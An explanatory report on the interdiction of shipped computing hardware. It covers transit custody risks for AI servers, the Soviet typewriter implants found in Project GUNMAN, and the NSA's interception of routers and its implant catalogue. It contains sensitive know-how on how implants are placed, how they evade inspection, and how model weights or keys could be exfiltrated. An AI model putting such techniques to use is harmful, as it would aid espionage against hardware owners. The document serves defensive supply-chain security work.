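# Interdiction of Shipped Computing Hardware and Implants Inserted in Transit

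## How servers travel and where they can be intercepted

In interdiction, someone intercepts a shipment on its way to the buyer, examines or alters the goods, and then sends them on. The best-known cases involve states. The Soviet Union bugged typewriters of the US embassy in Moscow, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) opened network equipment on its way to foreign targets, as leaked photographs of a router show. The same method could work on the servers that companies now ship around the world to train and run AI models. The freight forwarder Dimerco, in *The Logistics of Building a Global AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), puts the average AI server and rack system at nearly $4 million. These machines also spend days or weeks in the custody of people the buyer has never met.

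Anyone who brings such machines into a foreign country, or signs for them there, needs to know how likely it is that someone tampered with them on the way, what signs tampering would leave, and what reduces the risk.

### Interdiction, factory insertion and later tampering

*PA-Boot*, a 2022 paper on secure startup for computers with several processors, describes interdiction as a series of steps in which an adversary intercepts the shipment, takes the equipment apart, replaces or adds chips, repacks everything and releases it back into the supply chain. The US standards institute NIST uses a wider definition in its supply-chain entry *Threat Category*, which covers interception "for the purpose of substitution or manipulation". Including substitution is useful because swapping a complete network card leaves no solder marks on the board.

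Factory insertion is tampering during manufacture, before the product ships. The pagers and walkie-talkies that exploded in Lebanon in 2024 are an example. According to *When Everyday Devices Become Weapons* (2025), the attackers built a layered false supply chain, and production probably took place at an undisclosed site. The attackers did not need to intercept a shipment, and a buyer could not have detected the tampering by checking the seals on the boxes, because it happened before the boxes were sealed.

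Staff and visiting technicians can also tamper with a machine after installation, when they have the rack open and a reason to be there.

*Supply Chain Attack Framework and Attack Patterns* (Miller, 2013), a catalog of 41 attack patterns for the US Department of Defense, similarly separates attacks at a location, such as a hardware developer or an integrator's plant, from attacks on the physical flow between locations. It excludes attacks on systems already in service. For interception en route, the possible attackers are the people who pack, ship, receive or transfer the goods. One pattern, malware in the flash memory of a replacement server motherboard, could occur at the hardware maker, at the integrator or in transit, so finding an implant does not by itself establish where someone inserted it.

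The distinction matters because the precautions barely overlap. Seals, escorts and short routes protect a server only if it left the factory clean. Comparing a server with photographs from its own final test has the same limit, because a manufacturing-time attack may already be in place when someone takes the reference image, as Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor point out in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on circuit boards. To guard against factory insertion, a buyer needs a trusted sample from elsewhere, or cryptographic checks on the chips and their firmware. Access control, cameras and a second person in the room help guard against physical tampering by a technician.

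A factory certificate does not show that hardware remained secure during shipping. *Critical Infrastructure Security Goes to Space* (2023) describes this problem for industrial control modules, which often pass through many locations between assembly and deployment. Someone could intercept a verified module on the way and forward it, and the earlier verification would no longer hold.

### From the assembly plant to the rack

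A GPU server starts its journey as separate components. Evertiq's *Trump's first onshoring win isn't the iPhone* (June 2025), citing Nikkei Asia, reported that Taiwan made more than 90% of the GPU modules and boards for Nvidia's AI servers, while Foxconn was preparing to move a significant share to Houston. Nvidia says more than a million rack components for its newer Vera Rubin systems come together in Taiwan from 25 factory sites.

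*Supply Chain Topology*, published by the server maker Wiwynn, maps the company's own route. Its plants in Tainan, Taiwan, and Johor Bahru, Malaysia, make the boards and chassis. These go by air or sea to Mexico, Czechia or a second operation in Johor Bahru, where workers fit the key components, some shipped directly from their suppliers, and test whole racks. A board can therefore cross a border and sit in a customs shed before it is built into a server. The buyer normally has no part in that leg, and any seal the buyer requests goes on only afterward.

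The final rack test is probably the last time before delivery that people who know what the machine should contain see it open. A freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport and paperwork, then takes over. Dimerco recommends air freight for GPUs and fully assembled racks, and sea freight for cables, empty racks and other lower-value hardware. Some shipments then wait in a bonded warehouse, which stores goods under customs supervision before the owner has paid duty. Others go directly to customs clearance in the host state, the country where the data center is located.

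| Stage | Who holds the server | What the buyer can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Final assembly and rack test | Integrator | Test reports, serial numbers, photographs if the contract requires them |
| Collection and export warehouse | Forwarder or its subcontractor | Packing list, pickup scan |
| Departure airport or port | Ground handler or terminal operator | Status messages |
| Flight or voyage | Airline or shipping line | Position of the aircraft or ship |
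| Arrival terminal | Ground handler or terminal operator in the host state | Arrival scan |
| Customs hold | Host state's customs service | "Held" or "released", often little more |
| Bonded warehouse, if used | Warehouse operator under customs supervision | Stock records |
| Last-mile truck | Haulier, often a subcontractor | Position of the truck, if it carries a tracker |
| Loading dock and staging area | Site contractor, then the data center operator | The crate itself |

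Carrier tracking mostly records location. DHL offers milestone tracking on standard freight and real-time tracking on its data center service. Real-time tracking is better for finding a lost crate, but neither kind shows whether someone opened it. If a server spends two days in a warehouse as scheduled, the tracking record looks the same whether or not someone tampered with it there.

Photographs help more. Dimerco describes photos and video at every transfer point, with outside surveyors and camera coverage during loading. These records are meant to settle damage claims, but they also create a chain of custody, the record of who held a shipment, where and when. However, a picture of an intact crate doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the hardware inside.

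A server's exposure to tampering depends more on how long it waits in transit than on how far it travels. Opening a server, changing something and closing it neatly takes time and a work surface, which a warehouse offers and a moving truck mostly does not. Overhaul's *Building the future of AI with AI hardware security* similarly says that GPU shipments are often most vulnerable to theft while they wait, change hands or are ready for last-mile delivery. Overhaul sells cargo monitoring and so has an interest in this claim, but it is consistent with what tampering requires. *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, a post by the hardware engineer Bunnie Huang on bunnie's blog, names couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers as people who could tamper with a computer that left the factory intact.

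Forwarders can cut some of this waiting. Flexport advertises collection straight from the tarmac, which bypasses the handling terminal, and AIT Worldwide Logistics' *Cloud Computing Logistics Experts* offers trucks with two drivers so that the freight is never unattended. Insurers, however, may cap the value in one vessel or port terminal, and Dimerco responds by dispersing containers across several terminals while they await customs clearance. Dispersal is sensible against fire or theft, but it means more places to watch and more custody records to reconcile.

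The best public evidence that outsiders can get hold of AI servers in transit comes from cargo theft on the truck leg. *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*, published by Tom's Hardware, relays a WIRED investigation of two thefts in which attackers disabled the escort vehicles and the loaded trucks drove on and vanished. Investigators suspect the drivers. In both cases the carriers' registration numbers had recently changed hands, and criminals use such transfers to book freight under a legitimate company's name. WIRED could not confirm the incidents with five law enforcement agencies, though two people in freight security corroborated them. The tracking firm Verisk CargoNet counted 677 supply chain thefts of all kinds in the US and Canada in the second quarter of 2026, with estimated losses of $304.6 million, and noted that loads worth several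 million dollars routinely travel as ordinary dry freight. For the whole of 2025, Rogelberg (2026), in *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy*, gives a cargo theft total of $725 million.

These thefts show that a false carrier can obtain custody of a load without breaking anything. They are not interdiction, because the thieves keep what they take, but an intelligence service could use the same fraud and then deliver the load on time. Stolen equipment that is later recovered has a gap in its chain of custody, which a seal cannot fix. This summer, for example, police or investigators found $550,000 worth of network switches bound for Meta.

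The volume of deliveries makes it hard to inspect equipment at the loading dock. FedEx's *Inside The AI Data Center Supply Chain* gives 500 to 1,000 deliveries a day as a common range for AI data center construction projects. Many buyers also pay for "white glove" delivery, in which the logistics crew positions the equipment and helps test that it powers on. The first people to open the crate may then be contractors on a tight schedule, and the packaging may be thrown away the same day, so a buyer who wants to examine the seals has to arrange it before the truck arrives.

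### The parts that matter

A GPU server is several computers in one case. Its main processors (CPUs) run the operating system, and its GPUs do the arithmetic for AI models. The GPUs often sit on a separate board, commonly eight to a board, though some newer designs put them on the same board as the CPUs.

Firmware is software stored on a device's own chips that runs before and beneath the operating system. The boards' flash chips hold much of it, and they can be rewritten. This lets manufacturers deliver updates, and it is also why an intruder would want access to the chips.

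The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the server's board that lets administrators control the machine remotely, even when the server is switched off. It has its own processor, memory and flash. *Lights Out*, Moore's 2026 study of security flaws in these controllers, stresses that the BMC starts as soon as the machine has mains power, before any of the server's main software. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks does not change the BMC's firmware.

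Network cards connect the server to other servers and to outside networks. Many AI servers also contain a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. Network cards, DPUs and GPUs all use direct memory access (DMA), which lets them read and write the server's memory without going through its processor. DMA makes them fast, but it would also make a tampered card dangerous. Older computers typically don't limit DMA. Harrison and colleagues note that most modern processors include a unit that restricts which memory each device can reach, but only if someone has enabled it.

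Power supplies can contain more electronics than their job of converting incoming current suggests. Moore says they sit on the same internal management bus as the network card and the GPU, and that bus requires no credentials from the parts plugged into it.

A network switch has fewer kinds of parts than a server. One large switching chip moves the traffic, and a conventional processor beside it runs the switch's operating system and configures the chip. Flash memory holds the firmware, and many data center models also have a BMC. Optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light, plug into the front. They often ship in separate boxes, so they need their own custody records.

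### What an implant is and what it needs

An implant is hardware or firmware secretly added to a device so that an outsider can read data from it or control it. MITRE describes malicious component replacement as an attack in which the system works normally after deployment while the adversary communicates with it remotely. Passing a power-on test is therefore very weak evidence that a server has no implant.

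Added hardware is either an extra chip or a doctored version of a normal part, such as a cable, a network socket or a plug-in card. An inspector could in principle find it by eye or by X-ray. Altered firmware doesn't change how the board looks, but a cryptographic check can catch it. If a chip verifies the manufacturer's signature before it runs its firmware, the altered version fails, however small or well hidden the tampering device is. Harrison and colleagues argue that this would stop most known board-level attacks. They also report that typical BMCs loaded firmware without such a check when the researcher Trammell Hudson studied them. Signature checks would not stop a device that only draws power from the server and broadcasts the sound of the room.

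Either kind needs power. Firmware runs on a chip that already has it, and added hardware usually taps the server, since a battery runs down. An implant also needs a position from which it can reach something useful: a wire that carries passwords is worth more than a fan cable. Finally it needs a way to get data out, or commands in. (Sabotage is the exception, because an implant that is only meant to break the machine on a set date can work in silence.)

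Defenders have the most room to act when stolen data is leaving the data center. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from IAPS, lists the routes by which stolen model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, could leave: the main network, the management network, or a covert channel. A hidden radio link running at one megabit per second would need about 93 days to send a model with a trillion one-byte weights (8 × 10¹² bits), but only about a quarter of a millisecond to send a 256-bit encryption key. Stealing data in bulk therefore depends on a fast network connection, which the operator can restrict and monitor, but stealing keys and passwords does not.

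An intelligence service targeting a $4 million rack could easily afford a chip implant. Margin Research's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) cites Huang's estimates that a cruder implant would cost in the low tens of thousands of dollars, and one in a package barely larger than the chip itself in the middle hundreds of thousands. Changing a circuit board is also far easier than changing the inside of a chip, because the features on a board are a hundred to a million times larger, by Harrison and colleagues' estimate. Someone tampering with a server during a few days in a warehouse would therefore most likely work on its boards, plug-in parts and firmware.

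But the same Margin Research slides rank cheap counterfeit parts and components salvaged from electronic waste as the most likely supply-chain problems. A buyer who finds a chip that isn't on a server's parts list should take it seriously, but a counterfeit or an undeclared substitution is a more likely explanation than espionage.

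## Project GUNMAN: the bugged typewriters of the US embassy in Moscow

In July 1984, an NSA technician found a Soviet implant inside one of the electric typewriters from the US embassy in Moscow. Further searches brought the total to sixteen machines. The NSA called the operation to remove and search the embassy's equipment Project GUNMAN. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) gives the fullest public account. Maneki was a senior historian at the NSA's Center for Cryptologic History and worked from internal analysis reports and interviews with the people who did the searching, so the technical detail is unusually good. However, the account is also an agency's history of one of its own successes.

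### From the warning to the X-ray

In August 1983 the NSA learned that a friendly government had found a Soviet bug in equipment at its own embassy. Maneki doesn't name the country, but Crypto Museum's technical history *IBM Selectric Bug*, relying on a 2015 article by Alexander Korolkov, identifies it as France and places the bug in a teleprinter at the French embassy in Moscow.

NSA analysts went to examine the implant, which had been used against an American ally. A person without technical training could have installed it quickly, and its operators controlled it by radio. All but the best-trained technicians would probably have missed it, even after taking the equipment apart. Making its components required a large, modern industrial base. The analysts concluded that no one would build such a device to use only once, and that if the KGB, the Soviet security service, had used it against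 an ally, it had probably done the same to the Americans.

Walter Deeley, who ran communications security at the NSA, planned to replace all the electronic equipment in the embassy and examine the old equipment in the United States. Technicians could search it more thoroughly there than at the embassy. It was also safer, since the Soviets had a history of poisoning or otherwise injuring foreign technicians who investigated bugs in their countries' embassies. President Reagan signed the authorization in February 1984, and Deeley gave his staff 100 days to make the exchange.

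The embassy had no central inventory, so project staff obtained diagrams of the equipment from a few trusted embassy employees. The diagrams often didn't match what suppliers had delivered. About 10 tons of replacement equipment left for Moscow in May, under guard and in tamper-evident packaging, and roughly 11 tons of equipment came back. Ambassador Arthur Hartman told his staff that they were getting a communications upgrade.

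Typewriters were the only item the NSA could not fully replace. The embassy needed 250 IBM Selectrics, a popular electric model, but the NSA could find only 50 that worked with the local power supply. It put these in the most sensitive areas and left the existing typewriters in place elsewhere.

About 25 people searched the returned equipment. They looked each item over, X-rayed it and compared the film with that of a reference unit, a machine of the same type known to be clean. They started with the cipher machines, where many of them expected to find something, and reached the typewriters later. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician (Crypto Museum names him as Michael Arneson) noticed an extra coil on the power switch of a Selectric. He X-rayed the whole machine and found a mass of circuits near the keyboard.

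His colleagues argued about it the next morning. Some typewriters of the time had electronic memory, so extra circuits could be innocent. The location of the circuits, inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine, persuaded them that it was a bug. That argument may explain why the once-classified edition of the same history, NSA's *Learning from the Enemy*, dates the discovery to 24 July in its conclusions and to 23 July in the main text.

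The search might well have failed. One analyst had discouraged the wide use of X-rays because film was scarce. By his account, the team had used 10,000 sheets, while Polaroid made only about 3,000 a year. He later acknowledged that there was no other way to see the implant. The technician who found it credited luck and said he could easily have missed it after so many days of looking at film.

Six of the 44 typewriters returned from Moscow contained implants. The NSA then trained people from other agencies to examine machines on site, and they found seven more bugged typewriters in the Moscow embassy and three in the US consulate in Leningrad. Twelve of the sixteen were Selectric IIs and four were Selectric IIIs.

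### How the implant read the keys

Most typewriters of the period had a separate metal arm for each letter. The Selectric instead had a ball with all the characters embossed on its surface, and the machine tilted and turned the ball to bring the right one in front of the paper. According to Crypto Museum, each key pushed a metal strip with its own pattern of lugs, which moved some combination of six small arms. Two of the arms set the tilt of the ball and four set its rotation. Each arm either moved or stayed still, so their positions formed a six-bit code for each character.

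The Soviet engineers only had to read that code:

1. They replaced the six arms with others of the same shape, in non-magnetic metal with a strong magnet at the tip.
2. They replaced a support bar beneath the keyboard with a hollowed-out copy that held the implant. Six magnetometers, which sense magnetic fields, sat inside it, each lined up with one of the magnets. When a key moved some of the arms, the corresponding sensors registered the change.
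3. The implant's circuits reduced the result to four bits.
4. A small memory stored the four-bit values until it held eight of them.
5. A transmitter in the bar then sent all eight to a nearby listening post in one short radio burst, in a band around 30, 60 or 90 MHz. Some versions used part of the typewriter's own mechanism as the antenna.

The third step discarded information. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, and a Selectric II ball has 44 characters on each half, so some characters must have shared a value. Maneki says NSA analysts used probability to work out how the Soviets probably recovered the text, but she doesn't give the code. Crypto Museum guesses that the most common letters each had their own value and the rarer ones shared values. A reader could then resolve most of the ambiguity from context. If Q, X and Z shared a value, "e?it" could only be "exit". Numbers would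 have been harder to recover if digits shared values, because the surrounding words rarely determine a digit.

The implant could not register the space bar, tab, shift or backspace, because none of them moved the six arms. It also missed the hyphen, which sat at the ball's resting position, so typing it moved nothing. Crypto Museum also lists the carriage return and the underscore as undetected, and notes that capitals would have looked the same as small letters because the shift key turned the ball through a separate part that the implant didn't monitor. Even before the reduction to four bits, "Re-entry visa for Mr. Orlov" would have arrived as "reentryvisaformr.orlov", which is harder to read but still usable.

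Each burst carried eight four-bit values, or 32 bits, so a page with 2,000 readable characters took 250 bursts and about one kilobyte. A weak, intermittent transmitter could send so little data.

NSA engineers identified five generations of the implant. Three ran on batteries and contained eight, nine or ten cells. The other two drew mains power from the typewriter and could indicate whether the typewriter was switched on. The engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install an implant in half an hour. Crypto Museum estimates that the whole job, including unpacking and repacking, took under an hour.

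The deliveries, with dates and power sources from Maneki and the breakdown by model from Crypto Museum, were as follows.

| Shipped | Destination | Bugged machines | Model | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | Moscow | 1 | Selectric II | Battery |
| April 1977 | Moscow | 2 | Selectric II | Battery |
| April 1977 | Leningrad | 2 | Selectric II | Battery |
| November 1977 | Moscow | 1 | Selectric II | Mains |
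| February 1982 | Moscow | 5 | Selectric II | Mains |
| March 1982 | Leningrad | 1 | Selectric II | Battery |
| January 1984 | Moscow | 4 | Selectric III | Mains |

The bugging operation lasted about eight years, as accounts of the case usually say, but only one of the known machines was in place for nearly all of that time, and nine of the thirteen in Moscow arrived in 1982 or later. The list of known machines covers only those still in use in 1984, so any bugged typewriter the embassy had scrapped before then would have gone undetected.

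### Why inspectors missed it for eight years

The embassy had inspection teams, but much of their equipment dated from the 1950s, and the implant's designers seem to have known what that equipment could do.

The teams searched for hidden transmitters with spectrum analyzers, which show how much radio energy is present at each frequency. The implant's bursts were too short for the older analyzers to register, and they came at irregular intervals that depended on the typist's speed. Their frequencies were also close to those of Soviet television stations, whose much stronger signals covered them. Operators could also switch the implants off by remote control whenever an inspection team was in the area. Newer analyzers with memory might have caught a burst, but Maneki thinks it would still have taken luck, because the typewriter and the implant both had to be on while the analyzer was tuned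 to the right range.

Another instrument, the nonlinear junction detector, can find electronics even when they are switched off. It sends out a radio beam and detects harmonics, which are signals that electronic components give off at multiples of the beam's frequency. The implant filtered out its harmonics, which is the clearest sign that its designers had the American search methods in mind. Looking inside the typewriter didn't reveal the implant either, because the hollow bar appeared to be one solid piece. According to Crypto Museum, even a trained IBM service engineer could not have told it from the original.

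The Americans came close to finding the implants in 1978. Inspectors found an antenna inside an embassy chimney but could not work out its purpose. Crypto Museum says the antenna's length suited 60 and 90 MHz, two of the three bands the implants used, and suggests it relayed signals from the weaker early versions. A technician examined the embassy's typewriters in the same year. He assumed any implant would draw its power from the machine, so he X-rayed only the power switch, the start capacitor and the motor, and found nothing.

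Maneki explains the failure by saying that the implants of 1978 ran on batteries, which left the power parts unchanged. This isn't quite consistent with her own delivery dates, which include a machine with a mains-powered implant shipped to Moscow in November 1977. Perhaps it arrived after the inspection, or the technician didn't X-ray it, or he did and misread the film. Her explanation still holds for the other three machines sent to Moscow by then. The 1984 search succeeded by finding an extra coil in the power switch, which a battery-powered implant would not have had. By that time ten of the thirteen bugged machines in Moscow had mains-powered implants, so the technician's assumption had become a good one.

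Two accounts of 1978 disagree about how much US officials understood. In *Soviets regularly foil U.S. security efforts*, a Washington Times article, Gertz (1987) reported that US officials had discovered and thwarted KGB attempts to bug typewriters that year. But John Bainbridge, a State Department security engineer who was on the 1978 inspection, recalled in an interview that nobody understood what they had found until 1984 (Foreign Service Journal, 2024). Bainbridge's account is more credible because he was there and his version agrees with Maneki's. He also suspected that the Soviets realized at some point after the inspection that they could turn the devices back on. No known bugged machine arrived between November 1977 and February 1982. This gap could equally reflect Soviet caution or an embassy that ordered few typewriters in those years.

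The Soviets' rules for their own typewriters were a further clue. They forbade their staff to type classified material on electric machines. They sent manual typewriters for classified work to their embassies only by diplomatic pouch, and staff kept them in sealed containers when not in use. In the earlier edition of the history, the NSA counts these rules among the signs the State Department failed to act on.

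### What the Soviets may have read

Maneki calls the typewriters a lucrative source for the Soviets. The bugs captured what typists wrote before the embassy encrypted it. According to the Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Suspected Embassy Spying for Years* (1987), which relied on unnamed intelligence sources, one of the bugged machines was in Ambassador Hartman's office.

Nobody could determine how much information was lost. The FBI searched the inventory records but could not establish when each of the sixteen machines had arrived, where it had stood or who had used it. The State Department routinely destroyed such records after two years. Its staff also changed posts about every two years, and each new person responsible for buying and tracking typewriters had their own procedures. The shipping dates in the table come from NSA technical reports of October 1984, but they don't show whose letters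 were typed on a given machine in 1979.

From shipment to July 1984, the thirteen Moscow machines had a combined 43 or so years of possible use, which is a rough upper limit on exposure. The four that arrived in 1976 and 1977 account for two thirds of that. The embassy no longer had records for these years. The real figure must be lower, since the implants could transmit only when they were switched on by their operators and someone was typing.

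A State Department team wrote a damage assessment in July 1985. The NSA's earlier edition lists it in the notes, but censors removed much of the surrounding text, and the edition does not include the assessment's findings.

### Who installed the implants, and where

Maneki, citing an FBI report of March 1985, writes that Soviet intelligence "most likely" installed the implants while Soviet customs officials had control of the typewriters, before the machines reached the embassy or consulate. If she is right, GUNMAN is a case of interdiction by the host state and the closest historical precedent for tampering with a server during a customs hold, when a shipment is under customs control and out of its owner's sight.

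The Soviets had the opportunity to bug the typewriters in transit. Equipment for classified information had to travel by special courier, but Crypto Museum says that the typewriters were shipped through regular channels with batches of office furniture, without tamper-evident packaging. Soviet customs could inspect ordinary freight, unlike diplomatic cargo, and almost any customs delay would have allowed the hour of work each machine needed.

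Opportunity alone would be thin evidence, but the delivery pattern adds to it. In Crypto Museum's reconstruction, the five machines shipped in February 1982 all contained the same version of the implant, and the four shipped in January 1984 all contained a later one. None of the typewriters from the 1970s had a version from the 1980s. This is what one would expect if Soviet technicians modified each batch as it came through. If agents had been working inside the embassy at night, they would have had no reason to match the age of the implant to the age of the typewriter, and one would expect at least some newer implants in older machines. (The match is less telling for the 1984 batch, because those were all Selectric IIIs and may have needed their own version.)

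The distribution of the implants does little to show whether the KGB bugged the typewriters in transit or inside the embassy. Bainbridge said that the Soviets bugged as many typewriters as they could because they could not control where the machines went in the building. Yet six of the 44 machines from the sensitive areas had implants (about 14%), against seven of the remaining 200 or so (about 3%), if the embassy owned roughly the 250 it needed. Crypto Museum suggests that the KGB could have chosen its targets in transit by looking for typewriters with visible modifications to reduce stray electronic signals, which were likely to end up in sensitive offices. That would explain the difference, but so would agents entering the sensitive offices and choosing machines there.

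In April 1987, during a scandal over US Marine guards in Moscow, NZPA-Reuter's *Embassy typewriters wired to transmit* relayed a rival account from U.S. News and World Report, in which Soviet agents bugged the machines inside the embassy after Marines let them roam the building. Maneki writes that there was no indication of any American's involvement. Gertz's sources described another way in, saying that KGB agents entered with the firefighters during a fire at the embassy in 1977. But one night's access in 1977 could not explain the bugs in typewriters that arrived in 1982 and 1984, and bugging the machines on site would have required repeated entry in two cities.

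Someone may have opened at least one of the typewriters again after delivery. Crypto Museum reports that the batteries in the earlier implants carried dates of 1976 and 1979. If the 1979 batteries came from a machine delivered in 1977, someone must have replaced the originals after delivery. Later battery versions also had a test point under a screw, where a person with a probe could check the remaining charge. But both facts are consistent with tampering only in transit. The 1979 batteries may have been in the typewriter shipped to Leningrad in 1982, and technicians may have used the test point before they sent a machine on. Crypto Museum doesn't match the batteries to individual machines, so the dates don't show whether anyone opened one after delivery.

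Factory insertion is less likely. IBM made Selectrics in Lexington, Kentucky, and implants fitted there could have turned up in any American office. The NSA investigated US embassies around the world, but all sixteen known bugged machines were in the Soviet Union. The Wall Street Journal's sources mentioned similar, less serious breaches at embassies in Eastern Europe, but did not say they involved typewriters.

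The sources that agree with Maneki could all be relying on one FBI judgment. The Wall Street Journal wrote that the tampering "apparently" happened while the machines traveled unguarded to Moscow, and Gertz's sources also said that the KGB intercepted them before delivery. But these were anonymous officials speaking two years after the FBI report, and they may have been repeating it. They were not always well informed either. The Journal's sources said that the CIA director, William Casey, helped persuade Reagan to approve the operation, whereas Maneki says that the NSA did not trust the CIA with its plan and that the White House listed Casey among the few people to brief after the approval. Crypto Museum also agrees with Maneki, but it draws heavily on the NSA history.

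The existence of the implants is beyond reasonable doubt, because NSA engineers examined them. They were probably installed before delivery, mainly because the implant versions correspond to the shipments. The evidence that this happened in customs custody is weaker. Nobody has produced a customs log, a witness or a photograph, and Crypto Museum allows that the work may have taken place in Poland. Customs is the best guess because the Soviets had lawful possession of the crates there, with no American present. Even if tamper-evident seals had not prevented the tampering, they could have helped establish when it happened, since a broken seal on arrival would have indicated tampering before the crates reached the embassy.

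In 1988 the State Department built a facility to inspect and package all equipment, including typewriters, that it shipped to overseas posts for handling unencrypted text.

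## The NSA's interception of routers and servers

The NSA, which had investigated the KGB's typewriter implants in Project GUNMAN, was by 2010 carrying out its own interdictions of network equipment bound for foreign buyers. The evidence comes mostly from internal NSA documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked in 2013. NSA staff described the procedure in these documents, but no altered router or server seems to have surfaced in public. The GUNMAN investigators, by contrast, had the implants but had to infer how the KGB installed them.

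### The procedure and the photographs

The best account is the NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), a short June newsletter article for the agency's own staff. (SIGINT is signals intelligence, the interception of communications.) Its author headed a branch called Access and Target Development. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the article in May 2014 with *No Place to Hide*, his book about Snowden. It describes the following steps:

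1. Someone intercepts a shipment of servers, routers or other network devices on its way to a target.
2. The shipment goes to a secret location.
3. There, with the help of staff from Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA's hacking unit, someone installs a beacon in the devices. A beacon is an implant whose first job is to contact its operator and open the way for further access.
4. Workers repackage the devices.
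5. The devices go back into transit to their original destination.

The author doesn't say who intercepts the shipments, how long the detour takes, or whether the beacon is an extra chip or altered firmware. Greenwald writes, in a summary quoted in Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers*, that the NSA repackages the devices "with a factory seal". The newsletter article doesn't mention a seal, so this detail depends on his account. If he is right, an intact manufacturer's seal is weak evidence that a state with these resources hasn't tampered with a device.

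Two photographs accompany the article. In the first, people remove the tape from a box, and the caption identifies the packages as intercepted. Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA* points out that Cisco's name and logo are plainly visible on the box. The Desk's *Cisco slams NSA for intercepting packages en route to customers* describes four people, with more Cisco boxes around them, in what looks like part of a larger warehouse. The second shows a "load station", the NSA's name for the place where its staff install the beacons.

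The photographs support the claim that the NSA had Cisco equipment and handled the packaging carefully. They don't show the date, the place, the buyer or how the beacon works. There is also no reason to assume that these boxes were part of the operation the article later describes.

*In Letter to Obama, Cisco CEO Complains About NSA Allegations* (Hesseldahl, 2014) noted when the pictures came out that nobody had independently verified them. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, suggested that the first picture could show "a training exercise", according to Network Computing's *NSA Reports Prompt Chambers To Ask Obama For Changes* (2014). The caption suggests otherwise, though an editor could have illustrated the article with a picture from training. Even that would matter little, because the text describes real operations and the NSA would be unlikely to train people for work it didn't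 intend to do.

### Two documented targets

In one example from the newsletter article, a beacon "called back" to the NSA's covert servers several months after an interdiction. The NSA used this connection to take further control of the device and survey the network around it. The version that Greenwald published ends there and doesn't identify the target.

In January 2015, Der Spiegel released a fuller text, which Schneier (2015) quotes at length in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*. The target was the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, the state-run telephone company. The NSA knew beforehand that the devices were meant for the company's internet backbone, the main lines that carry the country's traffic. It learned that the company's mobile phone network used the same backbone only when it surveyed the network.

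The NSA had never broken into that mobile network before. According to the fuller version of the NSA article, the agency could now automatically extract billing records showing who called whom and where they were. This access led to the records of other mobile networks in the region, and to a switch from which the agency could extract the content of targets' calls.

An implant in one piece of network equipment gave the NSA access to much more than the traffic it had sought. How much an intruder gains depends heavily on what the buyer connects to the device, and the buyer can control those connections even if the device is compromised.

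It isn't clear why the beacon took months to call. The equipment may have been in storage or had no route to the internet at first, or the operators may have set the beacon to wait. In that case, a buyer could have monitored the device for its first week and wrongly declared it clean.

The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* describes a second case, from a 2013 NSA slide. The target was a network that carried classified phone calls over internet technology. It had ordered equipment from a manufacturer in China, and the NSA intercepted the order at an "overseas location" and installed beacons. According to the slide, the NSA also learned in detail how the target bought its hardware, which put the agency in a good position for future operations.

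In both cases the NSA knew who had ordered the equipment, and in the Syrian case it also knew what the equipment was for. An interceptor needs to know which crate to open, so order records and delivery schedules are worth protecting.

Both accounts are the NSA's descriptions of its own successes, written for colleagues or managers. They are good evidence that interdiction can work but little evidence of how often it fails, because a newsletter was unlikely to run an article about a beacon that never called back.

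### The catalogue of implants

Several months before Greenwald's book appeared, Der Spiegel's *Inside TAO-Tailored Access Operations* (2013) reported that when a target ordered a computer or accessories, TAO could divert the delivery to a secret workshop. Agents there loaded malicious software or fitted hardware that gave them access. They could do the rest of the work remotely.

In a companion article, Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker (2014), in *Shopping for Spy Gear*, described a 50-page internal catalogue of implants and other surveillance tools. An NSA division called ANT developed these tools, and other NSA staff could order them. The catalogue covered several kinds of equipment:

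- For PCs and servers, the developers preferred to put their code in the BIOS, the firmware on the main board that runs first when the machine starts.
- For hard drives, they altered the drive's own firmware. The catalogue covered drives from Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor and Samsung.
- For professional routers and firewalls, they offered software implants, including one for Juniper firewalls that could survive restarts and software upgrades.
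- They also built hardware into ordinary accessories, such as a monitor cable that let the NSA see what was on the screen and a USB plug that contained a radio.

The preference for firmware makes sense because antivirus software runs on top of the operating system and doesn't see code in the BIOS, and the machine appears to work normally. Like the BMC's firmware, this code survives the installation of a new operating system, and it can then load new spyware onto the machine. The developers called this "persistence". The X-ray comparison that uncovered the Soviet typewriter bugs would not detect such code.

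Prices ranged from nothing to $250,000. The monitor cable cost $30. The USB plugs came in packs of 50 for more than $1 million, or over $20,000 each. The price per plug is close to Huang's estimate for a crude chip implant.

The catalogue shows what the NSA could install, but not what it did install. It is also only a partial guide to interdiction, because the NSA could install many of the software implants over the internet and needed physical access only for the others. Der Spiegel's *NSA's Secret Toolbox*, another article in the series, says that many of the software tools date from 2008 and that the pages the magazine saw are very likely incomplete.

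Responding to other leaked documents from the same period, the BIOS firmware maker American Megatrends told The Intercept that the industry had taken "incredible steps towards security since 2012". The company has an obvious interest in saying so. But the security researcher Trammell Hudson said that many systems never receive a firmware update after they ship, so an attack on an old version can remain useful for years.

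US intelligence staff also considered where an adversary might hide an implant in their own machines. On a page of their internal wiki, they listed power supplies, network cards, disk controllers and GPUs. They described the network card as well placed to plant malicious software and send information out. The GPU interested them mainly because it could scan the screen, which is not much of a concern in a data center.

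### How often, where and with whose help

The number of intercepted shipments is unknown. Greenwald wrote that the NSA intercepted equipment "routinely", but the newsletter article only calls these operations some of TAO's "most productive", which refers to the value of the access.

Der Spiegel reported that TAO carried out 279 operations of all kinds in 2010. If TAO counted each interdiction as an operation, it carried out at most 279 interdictions that year. It could have altered more devices than that, since one operation might cover several crates. The magazine also reported that the NSA expected to have infiltrated around 85,000 computers by the end of 2013, the vast majority of them over the internet.

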